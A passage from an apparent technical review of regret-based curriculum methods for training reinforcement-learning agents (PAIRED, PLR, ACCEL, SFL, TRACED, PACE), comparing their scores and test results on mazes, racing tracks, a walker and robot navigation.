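|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist for A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialist for B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generalist leaning to A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Generalist leaning to B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

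Tossing a coin between the two specialists gives an expected return of 0.5 on each rare level, so the largest regret is 0.5, the lowest possible. Tossing a coin between the generalists gives 0.3 everywhere, and a regret of 0.7 on A and B. The curator responds to either choice by offering A and B equally often. Without updates on random levels, the specialists average 0.5 and the generalists 0.3, so training favours the specialists. But when half of the training levels are random, the specialists average only about 0.25 and the generalists still average 0.3, so training favours the generalists despite their higher maximum regret.

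In this example, the minimax-regret solution is a mixture of policies that fail completely on ordinary levels. This mixture limits the largest regret, but it is a poor choice for a robot that will spend nearly all its time on ordinary levels.

### What the theorem assumes

Jiang and colleagues prove a general bound. Suppose that all returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺, and that training has reached a Nash equilibrium between the learner, a regret-maximising curator and a random generator. The learner's largest regret is then at most

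R* + 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p),

where R* is the smallest maximum regret that any policy can achieve. (The printed statement has the inequality the other way round, but the proof supports this version.) For returns between 0 and 1, the extra term is 1 when p = 1/2. Regret cannot exceed 1 in that case, so the bound rules nothing out. At p = 0.9 the extra term is 0.2, and at p = 1 it disappears. Robust PLR corresponds to p = 1, and at equilibrium its learner is therefore a minimax regret policy.

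The curator in the theorem has access to the true regret and offers only the levels that maximize it over the entire level space. In practice, the curator ranks levels by a score, replays only levels that random sampling has already found, and gives some of the replay probability to stale levels, which have not been played recently. In the racing experiments below, staleness accounted for 70% of the replay probability, so selection by score probably happened mostly when tracks entered or left the buffer.

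Like PAIRED's guarantee, the theorem assumes an equilibrium that training may never reach. Jiang and colleagues add that replay depends completely on the quality of the generator's levels, and that random search may fail in larger level spaces. Even at an equilibrium, R* can be large if no single policy does well on every level.

### Racing tracks and mazes in 2021

Jiang and colleagues tested the methods in a top-down racing game. The learner receives a 96-by-96-pixel image and controls the steering, accelerator and brake. Each training track is a closed curve defined by 12 control points. The learner earns 1,000 points in total for driving over every tile of a track and loses 0.1 points at each time step. After five million training steps, the policies drove on the 20 Formula 1 tracks, which are too intricate to describe with 12 control points.

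The maze experiments used the grid from the PAIRED experiments, and each training maze had at most 25 wall blocks. The learners trained for 250 million steps and then attempted eight kinds of test maze. The table shows averages over ten training runs for each method.

| Method | Return on Formula 1 tracks | Success rate in test mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-maximising generator | not tested | 0.0 |
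| PAIRED | 19 | 0.2 |
| REPAIRED | 293 | 0.4 |
| Domain randomisation | 341 | 0.4 |
| PLR | 408 | 0.5 |
| Robust PLR | 534 | 0.6 |

On the racing tracks, Robust PLR clearly beat ordinary PLR with half as many updates. On many tracks it also had the highest return in the worst of ten attempts, a more direct measure of robustness than the average. AttentionAgent, then the leading system for this game, had trained for 8.2 billion steps and scored 477 points. Robust PLR's mean return was higher, but the comparison uses only one AttentionAgent training run.

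A mean of 534 is still far below the score for a clean lap of every circuit. It is also a poor measure of careful driving, because the reward does not penalise the car for leaving the playing field, although the episode ends if it strays too far from the track.

PAIRED's score of 19 reflects its drift to simple tracks that favour the antagonist. The protagonist got worse as training continued, and by the end it could not drive the game's original, easier tracks. REPAIRED combines PAIRED with level replay to prevent this. It keeps the trained generator but gives the protagonist and the antagonist separate replay buffers, and both train only on replayed levels. A companion theorem shows that, because the generator and the curators that select levels for replay all maximise regret, the policy at equilibrium is a minimax regret policy whatever the balance between them. Replay recovered much of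 the lost performance, but REPAIRED still did worse on the tracks than domain randomisation, which has no teacher.

The advantage of replay in the mazes depended on how many blocks the training mazes could contain. When the limit was 50 blocks instead of 25, domain randomisation and all the replay methods solved nearly every test maze after about 500 million steps, and domain randomisation beat PAIRED. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* points out that the 2020 comparison had limited domain randomisation to 25 blocks, while PAIRED could place 50. Some of PAIRED's original lead may therefore have come from its higher block limit.

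Replay also adds computing time. A maze run of 250 million steps took about 40 hours with domain randomisation, 100 with PLR and 160 with PAIRED. In the time PLR took, domain randomisation could have trained for two and a half times as many steps.

### Editing instead of starting over

PLR discards what it has learned about a level's structure whenever it samples a new one. If a difficult level needs ten walls in the right places, random sampling has to produce all ten at once. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, introduced ACCEL to build such levels gradually. The name stands for Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels. The cycle works like this:

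1. The program fills part of the buffer with starting levels, usually simple ones such as empty rooms.
2. In 80% to 90% of rounds, it replays a batch of stored levels and trains the learner on them. In the other rounds, it scores new levels from the generator without training on them.
3. After a replay, it copies some of the levels and makes a few changes to each copy, such as adding a wall or moving the goal.
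4. The learner plays the edited levels without training on them, and the program scores these episodes by positive value loss.
5. Edited levels with high enough scores enter the buffer, where they can become the starting point for further edits.

In the maze and walking experiments, the program makes random edits to the levels that the learner now handles best, those with a high return and a low score. The learner has little left to learn from these levels, but a few changes may make them useful again. In the lava experiment, the program edits the whole batch, and a trained editor chooses changes that raise the score.

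ACCEL assumes that levels a few edits apart have similar regret, so making small edits to one useful level should produce many others. Changing a single tile can break this assumption by blocking the only route to the goal, but ACCEL scores every edited level before training on it and can reject such cases.

The additional scoring costs little. For the same 20,000 updates in the mazes, ACCEL needed 369 million simulator steps and PLR needed 327 million.

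### From an empty room to a lava trap

Parker-Holder and colleagues show how a level develops through successive edits, starting from a small empty room. An untrained learner can still improve there by learning to walk to the goal. Once it reaches the goal reliably, the room's score falls, and copies with some lava, which kills the learner on contact, score higher. These edits leave a corridor that leads straight to the goal. Later edits narrow the corridor, so the learner has less room for a wrong step. Finally, an edit fills the corridor with lava, and the learner has to find a way around.

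If an edit had sealed off the goal completely, the learner would have failed, and its return would not have exceeded its value estimate. Positive value loss would therefore have been close to zero, and ACCEL would have made later edits to a different copy of the level.

"Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design" also measured how difficulty changed along one line of mazes by testing copies of the learner saved at four points in training. After 27 generations of edits, all four copies could solve the maze, and the earliest had the highest score. By generation 63, only the copies from after 15,000 and 20,000 updates achieved a high return, and the latest had the highest score. The edited mazes had become harder at roughly the rate the learner improved.

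Editing can also fill the buffer with closely related levels. In one lava experiment, a buffer of 4,000 levels with no new random ones contained many more levels edited from the same few ancestors than a buffer of 10,000 with 10% new levels. The learner trained with the less varied buffer did worse on rooms with ten lava tiles.

### The lava grid

The lava grid is the closest of the three ACCEL environments to a hazard test. The learner can see the whole room, which is 7 by 7 tiles. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 for each step, and touching lava ends the episode without the goal reward. The table gives test scores after about 20 million steps, averaged over five training runs.

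| Test level | Failure-maximising | PAIRED | Domain randomisation | PLR | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 10 lava tiles | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| 20 lava tiles | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Hand-designed lava crossing | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

ACCEL does best at each density of random lava, although some of the differences are small given only five runs. All the methods fail almost every time on the hand-designed crossing, the only test outside the training distribution. Some random rooms with 20 lava tiles may have no route to the goal, so a perfect score on that test may be impossible.

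The reward is the more serious limitation for a robot. Touching lava carries no penalty beyond losing the chance to reach the goal, and each step reduces the reward, so dying quickly scores better than a long unsuccessful search. A learner that dies after five steps loses 0.05, while one that stays alive for 50 steps without finding the goal loses 0.5. The scores also don't separate deaths from episodes that ran out of time. The experiment tests whether ACCEL helps a learner succeed when mistakes are fatal, but not whether the learner would give up some speed or reward to keep its distance from the lava.

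### Larger mazes

In the 2022 maze experiments, training mazes contained up to 60 blocks. ACCEL started from empty rooms and averaged a 90% success rate over 12 test mazes, compared with 71% for PLR, 62% for domain randomisation, 39% for PAIRED and 5% for the failure-maximising generator. The figures for PAIRED and the failure-maximising generator came from the 2021 runs, which had longer training.

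Parker-Holder and colleagues then tested the policies, which had trained on a 15-by-15 grid, on mazes of 51 by 51 tiles. ACCEL solved 53% and PLR 25%, while the others failed. The ACCEL policy roughly followed the left-hand wall, which works in any maze of this type, regardless of size. At 101 by 101 tiles, ACCEL solved only 8% and PLR 4%. The researchers suspect that the policy's memory, rather than the curriculum, limited performance at that size.

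Another comparison shows that the gain came from editing. After 10,000 updates, ACCEL had a success rate of 79%, compared with 58% when the program scored additional random levels instead of edited ones. With an editor trained to raise the score, the rate was 74%, so ACCEL's random edits worked at least as well as learned ones.

ACCEL's success rate differed widely between the two sets of runs that Mediratta and colleagues reported, so the size of its lead is less certain than whether it leads at all.

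### The two-legged walker

BipedalWalker is a two-dimensional simulation of a robot with two legs and four motors. The learner senses its joint angles, its ground contacts and the terrain just ahead. Eight numbers define the terrain. One sets the roughness of the ground, one sets the number of stairs, and the other six set the minimum and maximum stump height, pit width and stair height. ACCEL starts from nearly flat ground and edits a level by slightly raising or lowering one of these numbers, for example by 0.2 for stump height or 0.4 for pit width.

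Parker-Holder and colleagues tested the policies after 30,000 updates, or about two billion simulator steps for ACCEL. The six test courses were flat ground, a mixed "hardcore" course, and four courses with one feature each (stairs, pits, stumps or rough ground). The hardcore course counts as solved if the average return is above 300. The table shows averages over ten training runs and includes ALP-GMM, an earlier method that adapts the distribution of terrain to the learner's recent performance.

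| Method | Hardcore course | Average of six courses |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-maximising generator | −44 | −6 |
| PAIRED | −47 | −3 |
| Domain randomisation | 24 | 61 |
| ALP-GMM | 30 | 79 |
| PLR | 83 | 103 |
| ACCEL, starting from random terrain | 163 | 141 |
| ACCEL, starting from easy terrain | 236 | 203 |

No method solved the hardcore course by the official standard. A learner trained only on that course for a billion steps scored 239. ACCEL scored almost the same, 236, and its policy could also handle other courses.

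The learner loses 100 points if it falls in this game. Parker-Holder and colleagues suggest that the weaker methods gave it so many levels that were too hard that it learned to avoid falling instead of trying to walk forward. Like the delivery robot that never leaves its charging station, such a policy has high regret wherever the task is possible, so a regret-based curriculum should discourage standing still.

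A second experiment used five of the eight terrain numbers to allow a comparison with POET, an evolutionary method that trains a population of walkers, each specialised for its own terrain. Over time, a growing share of the levels in ACCEL's buffer fell into POET's "extremely challenging" class. On random levels from that class, however, ACCEL's single policy succeeded only 12% of the time, compared with 1% for PLR and 2% for ALP-GMM. It also succeeded 12% of the time on stairs, which were not part of its training in this experiment.

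Starting from easy terrain accounts for about 60% of ACCEL's lead over PLR in the walker's six-course average. In the mazes, an easy start raised the success rate only from 88% to 90%. A designer can start a robot on flat ground without measuring regret, and Gilewicz and colleagues later tested on four-legged robots how much of the benefit comes from such a start.

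## Do the scores used in practice measure regret?

The scores used in practice mostly did not measure regret in the most direct test so far. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found that the two standard scores, positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo, often favoured levels the learner had already mastered, where regret is close to zero. Training worked well when the researchers used a score close to true regret instead, so the estimates seem to be at fault. Newer methods are designed either to estimate regret more accurately or to use another measure of a level's usefulness.

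### The cost of computing regret directly

The obvious way to measure regret is to train a separate near-optimal policy on each level and compare its return with the learner's, as a 2022 method called FARR does. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, on a fixed computing budget, estimating regret more accurately for each level leaves fewer levels to choose from. If a near-optimal policy took 10 million simulator steps to train, scoring a buffer of 4,000 levels once would take 40 billion, about a hundred times as many as ACCEL's whole training run on mazes.

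PAIRED avoids most of this computation by using one antagonist for all levels, but the antagonist learns from the same levels as the protagonist. Mead and colleagues tested PAIRED on mazes where a locked door can block the way to the goal. If neither policy has learned to use the key, the estimated regret is zero, so the generator is not rewarded for building more such mazes. PAIRED's policies did extremely poorly on test mazes that required the key.

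The scores in PLR and ACCEL take little compute to calculate, but they come from the learner's own episodes, which contain little information about how well a better policy would do.

### A navigation task with a laser scanner

Rutherford and colleagues built the JaxNav simulator to bring this research closer to robotics. A square robot, half a metre wide, drives through an 11 by 11 metre map in which walls can fill up to 60% of the cells. It receives its own speed, the direction of the goal and distance readings from a laser scanner with a 6-metre range. It outputs a target speed of up to 1 metre per second and a target turning rate, and the simulator limits how quickly both can change.

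The robot gains 4 points for reaching the goal and loses 4 for a collision. It also loses 0.01 points at every step and a further 0.1 at each step within 0.4 metres of an obstacle, and it gains a little for moving closer to the goal. The gaps between obstacles are about as tight as those in the BARN Challenge, an annual competition for real robots of this type.

### Testing the scores on 2,500 levels

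Rutherford and colleagues took the best policy that PLR had trained with maximum Monte Carlo and ran it on random JaxNav levels. They selected 2,500 of these levels, split evenly into ten bins by success rate, ranging from levels the robot never solved to levels it always solved. They then ran the policy again on the selected levels and compared each score with the success rate p and with learnability, p(1−p).

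Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much between levels that many mastered levels scored as high as useful ones. Using the total reward instead of the success rate gave the same pattern.

If success earned 1 and failure earned 0, regret on a solvable level would be 1−p, where p is the robot's success rate, so a score that measured regret would fall as p rose. The comparison is less clear for levels that the robot never solved, because some may be impossible, and an impossible level has zero regret and should score low. But a level that the robot always solves has little regret left, apart from any time it could save, so a high score there is a mistake.

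The levels that the methods stored during training show the same problem. The table gives averages over three training runs. The highest possible learnability is 0.25.

| Levels | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR buffer, positive value loss | 85% | 96% | 0.01 |
| PLR buffer, maximum Monte Carlo | 84% | 98% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL buffer, positive value loss | 94% | 95% | 0.01 |
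| ACCEL buffer, maximum Monte Carlo | 97% | 100% | 0.01 |
| Random levels | 69% | 99% | 0.01 |
| Levels selected for learnability | 59% | 61% | 0.22 |

By this measure, the buffers were hardly more useful than random levels. Their higher mean success rates suggest that the scores filtered out many hopeless levels but kept the mastered ones. Rutherford and colleagues found that learnability was also very low among the 50 highest-scoring levels, which matter more than the average because replay favours them.

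### Why a mastered level can score highly

Rutherford and colleagues suggest that poor value estimates are the cause. The robot sees only its surroundings, so it often cannot tell whether a level is easy or hard, which makes its prediction of the return unreliable.

An invented example shows how this could reverse the ranking. Two levels, A and B, look identical at the start. The learner always succeeds on A and earns 1. On B it has always driven into a dead end and earned 0, although it could succeed by turning back. It therefore predicts 0.5 at the start of both levels. The table shows what the first step contributes to each score, without discounting.

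| Level | Return | Prediction | Positive value loss | Maximum Monte Carlo | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |

Both scores favour A, where the learner has nothing left to learn. Mead and colleagues make a similar criticism of positive value loss, which is high when the learner does better than it expected. On a hard level, the learner is more likely to do worse than it expected.

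Rutherford and colleagues also swapped the scores between methods. PLR and ACCEL improved when they used learnability instead of maximum Monte Carlo, and their own method got worse when it used positive value loss. This is good evidence that the score matters, but it doesn't show why. Testing the hypothesis about value estimates would require improving the estimates while keeping the score formulas the same.

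### How well true regret works

In JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues approximated true regret by scoring each level as 1−p and sampling only solvable levels. This "perfect regret" was the only alternative that matched their own method on both the worst random levels and a set of hand-designed ones. It can't be used in ordinary training, because it requires knowing in advance which levels are solvable. The same score did badly when the sample could include unsolvable levels.

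Monette and colleagues found further support in grid mazes, where a program can calculate the best possible return from the shortest route. On the worst solvable mazes, their method with exact regret did clearly better than any other they tested, including selection by learnability. Regret therefore seems to be a good target in both domains, at least when the best return or a list of solvable levels is available.

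### Sampling for Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues' own method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), does not estimate regret. It looks for levels that the learner solves sometimes but not always. In JaxNav it works as follows:

1. The program draws 5,000 random levels.
2. The learner plays each level for 2,000 time steps without training on it.
3. The program works out the success rate p on each level and keeps the 100 levels with the highest p(1−p).
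4. The learner trains on levels drawn at random from these 100 for 50 rounds of updates.
5. The program discards the list and starts again with the improved learner.

In the grid mazes, the program keeps 1,000 levels, and half of the training levels are new random ones.

The formula p(1−p) multiplies the learner's success rate, p, by its room to improve, 1−p. The success rate matters because each success gives the learner a good example to learn from. The same formula arises in a simple model where a single number x represents the learner's skill on a level and p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The slope of this curve is p(1−p), so a small gain in skill raises the success rate most when p is 0.5 and hardly at all when p is near 0 or 1. The formula is also the variance of an outcome that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

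If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, learnability on a solvable level equals regret multiplied by the success rate. The two rank levels differently when success is rare:

| Success rate | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

SFL therefore does not target minimax regret and lacks its guarantees. If a robot fails every time on some solvable staircase, SFL will not select that staircase until the robot has learned enough elsewhere to climb it occasionally.

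Rutherford and colleagues also tested other shapes for the formula. Moving the peak from a success rate of 50% to 60% worked slightly better in JaxNav, but a peak at 99% worked badly. Giving the same score to every level with a success rate strictly between 0% and 100% did worse than p(1−p) but still beat PLR and ACCEL. Much of the benefit therefore comes from leaving out levels the learner always solves or always fails.

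SFL needs a fast simulator. Each search in JaxNav takes 10 million simulator steps, while the 50 rounds of training that follow take about 6.6 million. The search is still quick because the program runs thousands of levels in parallel and doesn't update the policy. A JaxNav run took 46 minutes with SFL, 42 with ordinary PLR or ACCEL, and 84 with Robust PLR. With a slower simulator, the extra steps could add much more time.

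The method also assumes that each level ends in success or failure and that chance does not affect how the level unfolds. A level decided by a coin toss would have a 50% success rate and the highest possible learnability, even though practice could not improve the result.

### Results on the worst levels

Earlier studies mostly tested policies on a few hand-designed levels. Rutherford and colleagues argue that such a set is arbitrary and does not test the main claim of environment design, that it protects against the worst solvable cases. They instead used conditional value at risk (CVaR). They drew 10,000 random levels in which a route to the goal exists, ran each policy ten times on every level, and picked out the levels where that policy did worst. They then ran the policy again on those levels to get the reported success rate, and repeated the calculation for different shares of the 10,000.

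With one robot in JaxNav, all the methods had similar average success rates over the full set of levels. SFL did better than domain randomisation, PLR and ACCEL on the worst levels, and this held for a wide range of shares of levels counted as the worst. The advantage was larger with four robots sharing a map, where PLR and ACCEL did no better than domain randomisation.

In the grid mazes, most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed tests, but SFL was clearly ahead on the worst random mazes. When the test mazes had at most 30 walls instead of 60, the difference almost disappeared. SFL also beat PLR and domain randomisation with the same computing time in XLand-Minigrid, a grid world where the rules and goals change from task to task. ACCEL could not be used there because the tasks came from a fixed database that it cannot edit.

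Rutherford and colleagues gave the older methods a fair chance, spending 90 tuning runs on PLR and 270 on ACCEL in JaxNav, compared with 60 on SFL. But the training levels and the CVaR test levels came from the same random generator, so the test measures robustness to rare levels of a familiar kind, not to hazards that the generator cannot produce.

### Maximised Negative Advantage

Other researchers have kept regret as the target and tried to estimate it better. Mead and colleagues' score, Maximised Negative Advantage, uses the learner's most optimistic moment in an episode as evidence of what is possible. If the learner reached a situation from which it can expect a return of 0.9, a better policy could go straight there and earn at least that much. In a deterministic level with correct value estimates, this gives a lower bound on regret:

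Regret ≥ max over k of [ r_0 + γr_1 + … + γ^(k−1)·r_(k−1) + γ^k·V(s_k) ] − V(s_0).

The expression in brackets is the reward collected up to step k plus the return predicted from there.

Suppose a learner predicts returns of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5 during an episode, then fails and earns nothing. The bound is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The practical score also compares the highest prediction with what happened afterwards, which gives 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 over the whole episode. It averages such comparisons over different time spans and starting points. Positive value loss would be zero for this episode.

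The score still relies on value estimates, so if the learner wrongly estimated it was close to success, the supposed lower bound could exceed the true regret. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero on any level the learner has never solved. In the example with levels A and B, the first step would now contribute nothing on A. B would also score zero at first, but after one success on B, a failed attempt would contribute 0.5, and the program would rank the two levels correctly.

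### Building the level as the learner explores it

Mead and colleagues combine this score with a new trained generator, DEGen (Dynamic Environment Generation). PAIRED's generator finishes a maze before the learner enters it, then receives one reward for the whole design. DEGen fills in squares only when they come into the learner's view, so it doesn't design parts of the maze that the learner never sees. It receives a reward for each part of the episode, so it can connect a high score with the walls or doors that caused it.

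The table gives success rates on hand-designed test levels, averaged over eight training runs. In the key mazes, the learner must unlock a door. The three sizes are those of the training mazes. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the learner pushes boxes onto marked squares.

| Method and score | Plain mazes | Key mazes, 13×13 | Key mazes, 17×17 | Key mazes, 21×21 | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.76 | 0.52 | – | – | 0.00 |
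| SFL | 0.88 | 0.68 | – | – | 0.02 |
| PLR, positive value loss | 0.75 | 0.03 | – | – | 0.13 |
| PLR, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.83 | 0.29 | – | – | 0.36 |
| PLR, negative advantage | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.87 | 0.45 | – | – | 0.16 |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.86 | 0.72 | – | – | 0.51 |
| ACCEL, negative advantage | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
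| DEGen, negative advantage | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.49 |

In the small key mazes, changing only the score raised PLR's success rate from 0.29 to 0.84. With either older score, PLR did worse than domain randomisation. SFL did better but fell well short of PLR with the new score. Mead and colleagues suggest that an episode's final outcome may carry too little information when a few levels require an extra skill.

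In Sokoban, by contrast, ACCEL did much better with maximum Monte Carlo than with the new score. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, and many of the rest are hard, so finding difficult levels may matter less there than finding manageable ones. Which score works best seems to depend on the levels that random sampling usually produces.

DEGen's clearest advantage is in the largest mazes. In the 17-by-17 mazes, it performed about as well as PLR using the same score. It took about four times as long to train as PLR or ACCEL, and the table compares methods after equal numbers of learner updates, not equal computing time. Applying DEGen to a robot would require knowing which terrain parameters affect what the robot currently senses. The equivalent is easy to work out in a grid maze, but Mead and colleagues expect it to be harder in real robotics applications.

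### TRACED adds errors in predicting the world

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, also set out to improve the estimate of regret. They train a network to predict what the learner will observe next and add its average error to positive value loss:

Estimated regret = PVL + α · (average prediction error).

They argue that a policy can fall short by misjudging where its actions lead, as well as by misjudging the value of a situation. A second term, called co-learnability, estimates whether practice on one level helps with others. After the learner trains on a level, the program checks how much the estimated regret falls on the levels replayed next. TRACED ranks levels by the weighted sum of the two terms and otherwise follows ACCEL.

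After 10,000 updates, TRACED solved 70% of attempts on 12 test mazes, about 1.22 times ACCEL's rate. On the two-legged walker's six test courses, its average return was 90, compared with 50 for ACCEL. Removing either term lowered the average in both domains. Some of the other differences are small compared with the variation between runs. In mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, for example, TRACED solved 27% after 10,000 updates and ACCEL solved 20% after 20,000, each with a spread of more than 20 percentage points.

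The prediction error is an odd component for an estimate of regret, because it can stay above zero even when the policy is perfect. A robot may be unable to predict what it will see around the next corner and still drive the best possible route. The new term may therefore help by favouring unfamiliar levels rather than by measuring regret more accurately.

The weights also matter. Changing one or both of them by a quarter gave average maze success rates between 45% and 67%, although Cho and colleagues ran each of these settings only once. They left SFL out because it had not outperformed PLR on grid mazes. This is true of the hand-designed mazes, but SFL did better than PLR on the worst random ones.

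### PACE measures how much the policy changes

Yuan and colleagues replace regret with a measure of learning. Their method, PACE, tries out a training update on a level and scores the level by how far the update moves the policy's parameters. If θ stands for the parameters, J for the expected return on the level and η for the step size, a small step along the gradient gives

θ_new − θ_old = η∇J, so the improvement in J ≈ ‖θ_new − θ_old‖² / η.

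A larger change in the parameters should therefore mean a larger improvement. PACE computes the score without extra episodes, then discards the trial update.

Yuan and colleagues describe the derivation as a motivation under idealised assumptions. One gap is that real updates are noisy because they come from a limited sample of episodes. The expected squared size of a noisy update equals the squared size of the average update plus the variance of the update. A level with erratic outcomes can therefore move the parameters a long way without improving the policy, much as SFL can give a high score to a level whose outcome is a coin toss.

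PACE averaged a success rate of 83% on the 12 test mazes, compared with 70% for PLR, 65% for ACCEL and 60% for domain randomisation. But Yuan and colleagues had selected settings using the same 12 mazes, and they did not compare PACE with SFL. PACE also had the highest average reward, 31.2, in Craftax, a survival game with a large, randomly generated world. Domain randomisation came second with 27.7, ahead of PLR with 25.4 and ACCEL with 22.7, so choosing levels by the older scores worked less well there than choosing them at random.

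*Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) measures learning more directly. It tests the learner on a fixed set of levels before and after each round of training, and rewards a trained generator for the total improvement, minus a penalty for uneven progress. This requires repeated testing, but the generator gets no reward for an erratic update unless performance improves.

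### A convergence guarantee, and what it leaves out

Even a perfect score would be of limited use if the generator and the learner never converged. Monette and colleagues' method, which learns a probability for each level in a list, has been proven to converge only for scores where the generator's gain is the learner's loss, such as regret or the negative of the return. This excludes learnability, because a learner that improves from a success rate of 10% to 50% also raises the generator's score. The proof also requires the list of levels to stay fixed, and it applies to the best policy found during training, which may not be the last one. Bringing that policy within a distance ε of a point where small changes no longer help may take a number of updates proportional to 1/ε⁴, so halving ε could take 16 times as many.

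The entropy term, which keeps the probabilities spread out, also changes the goal. With N levels and an entropy weight of α, the quantity the learner minimises can exceed the largest regret by up to α·ln N. In the maze experiments with exact regret, N was 4,000 and α was 0.032, so the difference could reach 0.27, compared with a highest possible return of 1. The learner is therefore partly minimising regret across many levels instead of only the largest regret.

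The method did best with exact regret in the grid mazes, but in XLand-Minigrid it beat earlier methods only when it used learnability, which the proof doesn't cover. For Craftax, where episodes don't simply end in success or failure, Monette and colleagues extended learnability to graded returns. Their version multiplies the standard deviation of a level's returns by a factor that is highest when the level's average return is close to the average over all levels. This could suit a walking robot that earns partial credit for distance, although it still assumes that the level has no randomness.

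### The same few test domains

The evidence for the newer scores overlaps heavily.

| Method | What it scores | Test domains | Compared with SFL? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFL | Learnability | JaxNav, grid mazes, XLand-Minigrid | – |
| Negative advantage, DEGen | An estimate of regret | Grid mazes, key mazes, Sokoban | Yes |
| TRACED | An estimate of regret plus transfer between levels | Grid mazes, two-legged walker | No |
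| PACE | Change in the policy's parameters | Grid mazes, Craftax | No |
| Monette and colleagues | Exact regret, positive value loss or learnability | Grid mazes, XLand-Minigrid, Craftax | Yes |

Every method was tested on grid mazes, but the results vary widely between studies. ACCEL averaged 90% on the 12 test mazes in its original experiments, 65% in Yuan and colleagues' comparison, and roughly 57% after the shorter training in Cho and colleagues' comparison. That range is wider than any improvement reported on these mazes for TRACED or PACE, and PACE's 83% is lower than ACCEL's original result. The studies used different amounts of training and different settings, so the methods cannot be ranked by comparing figures across papers. The range also shows how much a new score's lead depends on how well the older method happened to run.

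The ranking of the methods changes outside the plain mazes. Negative advantage is far ahead in the key mazes but loses to maximum Monte Carlo with ACCEL in Sokoban. SFL does well in JaxNav and poorly in Sokoban. A robotics team would therefore have to compare scores in its own simulator. JaxNav is the closest of these domains to a real wheeled robot finding its way around obstacles, but Monette and colleagues left it out, partly because the single-robot results were already near the maximum.

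## Do these methods avoid unsolvable scenarios?

Regret-based methods usually filter out most unsolvable scenarios, but the scores they use in practice do not guarantee it. Exact regret is zero on any level where every policy does equally badly, so maximising it does not favour such levels. The estimates in PAIRED, prioritized level replay (PLR) and ACCEL can give an impossible level a positive score if chance affects the return or the learner's value estimate is wrong. Some researchers therefore check directly whether a level is solvable. The result depends on which policy attempts the level and how much that policy can observe.

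### When an impossible level still carries regret

A level is unsolvable if no policy succeeds on it, but some failures can be worse than others. Suppose a trolley rolls out of a doorway so late that a delivery robot cannot avoid hitting it. The robot hits it at 1 metre per second if it keeps going and at 0.3 if it brakes, and the penalty equals the speed of impact. A policy that keeps going then has a regret of 0.7, so a regret-maximising generator may well choose this level. Training on it would be useful because the robot would learn to brake.

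Rutherford and colleagues' JaxNav reward has the same property. With their discount factor of 0.99, the small penalties for each time step add up to at most 1 point, however long the episode lasts, while a collision subtracts 4. On a map where walls seal off the goal, a robot that immediately drives into a wall gets about −4, while one that waits in open space gets about −1. The first robot therefore has a regret of about 3, even though the map is unsolvable. In the grid mazes, every failure gets a reward of zero, so a sealed maze has zero regret.

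The success guarantee from Dennis and colleagues allows for limited differences among failing returns. But once the learner's regret on every solvable level is smaller than the spread of those returns, even an exact regret-maximiser can select unsolvable levels.

### How the estimates score an impossible level

PAIRED subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return. Suppose the two policies are identical, each succeeds half the time, and success earns 1. In four attempts the antagonist succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1/2)⁴ = 0.94, so the estimated regret averages 0.94 − 0.5 = 0.44. If the outcome depends on chance events in the simulator that no policy can influence, the true regret is zero.

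The same bias can make an impossible level look useful. If a walking robot earns up to 1 point for the distance it covers before an unavoidable fall, its return might vary randomly and uniformly between 0 and 1. The antagonist's best of four attempts would then average 0.8 and the protagonist's mean would be 0.5, so PAIRED's generator would receive an average reward of 0.3 for a level where neither policy can improve. With ten antagonist attempts, it would receive 0.41. Using the antagonist's average return instead of its best would remove this bias, but would also ignore the highest return the antagonist had shown to be possible.

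In their best settings for the mazes, Dennis and colleagues also replaced negative estimates with zero, hoping to reduce noise. This adds another, smaller bias. If the estimated difference between two equally good policies is +0.2 half the time and −0.2 the other half, it averages zero, but replacing the negative values with zero raises the average to 0.1. Neither bias affects an impossible maze, because every attempt earns exactly zero.

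Maximum Monte Carlo scores a level by subtracting the learner's value estimate from its highest return so far on that level. In the example of the unavoidable fall, an accurate estimate stays at 0.5, but the highest return rises on average with each replay. After ten attempts it averages 0.91, which gives an average score of 0.41. An estimate that is too low raises the score further.

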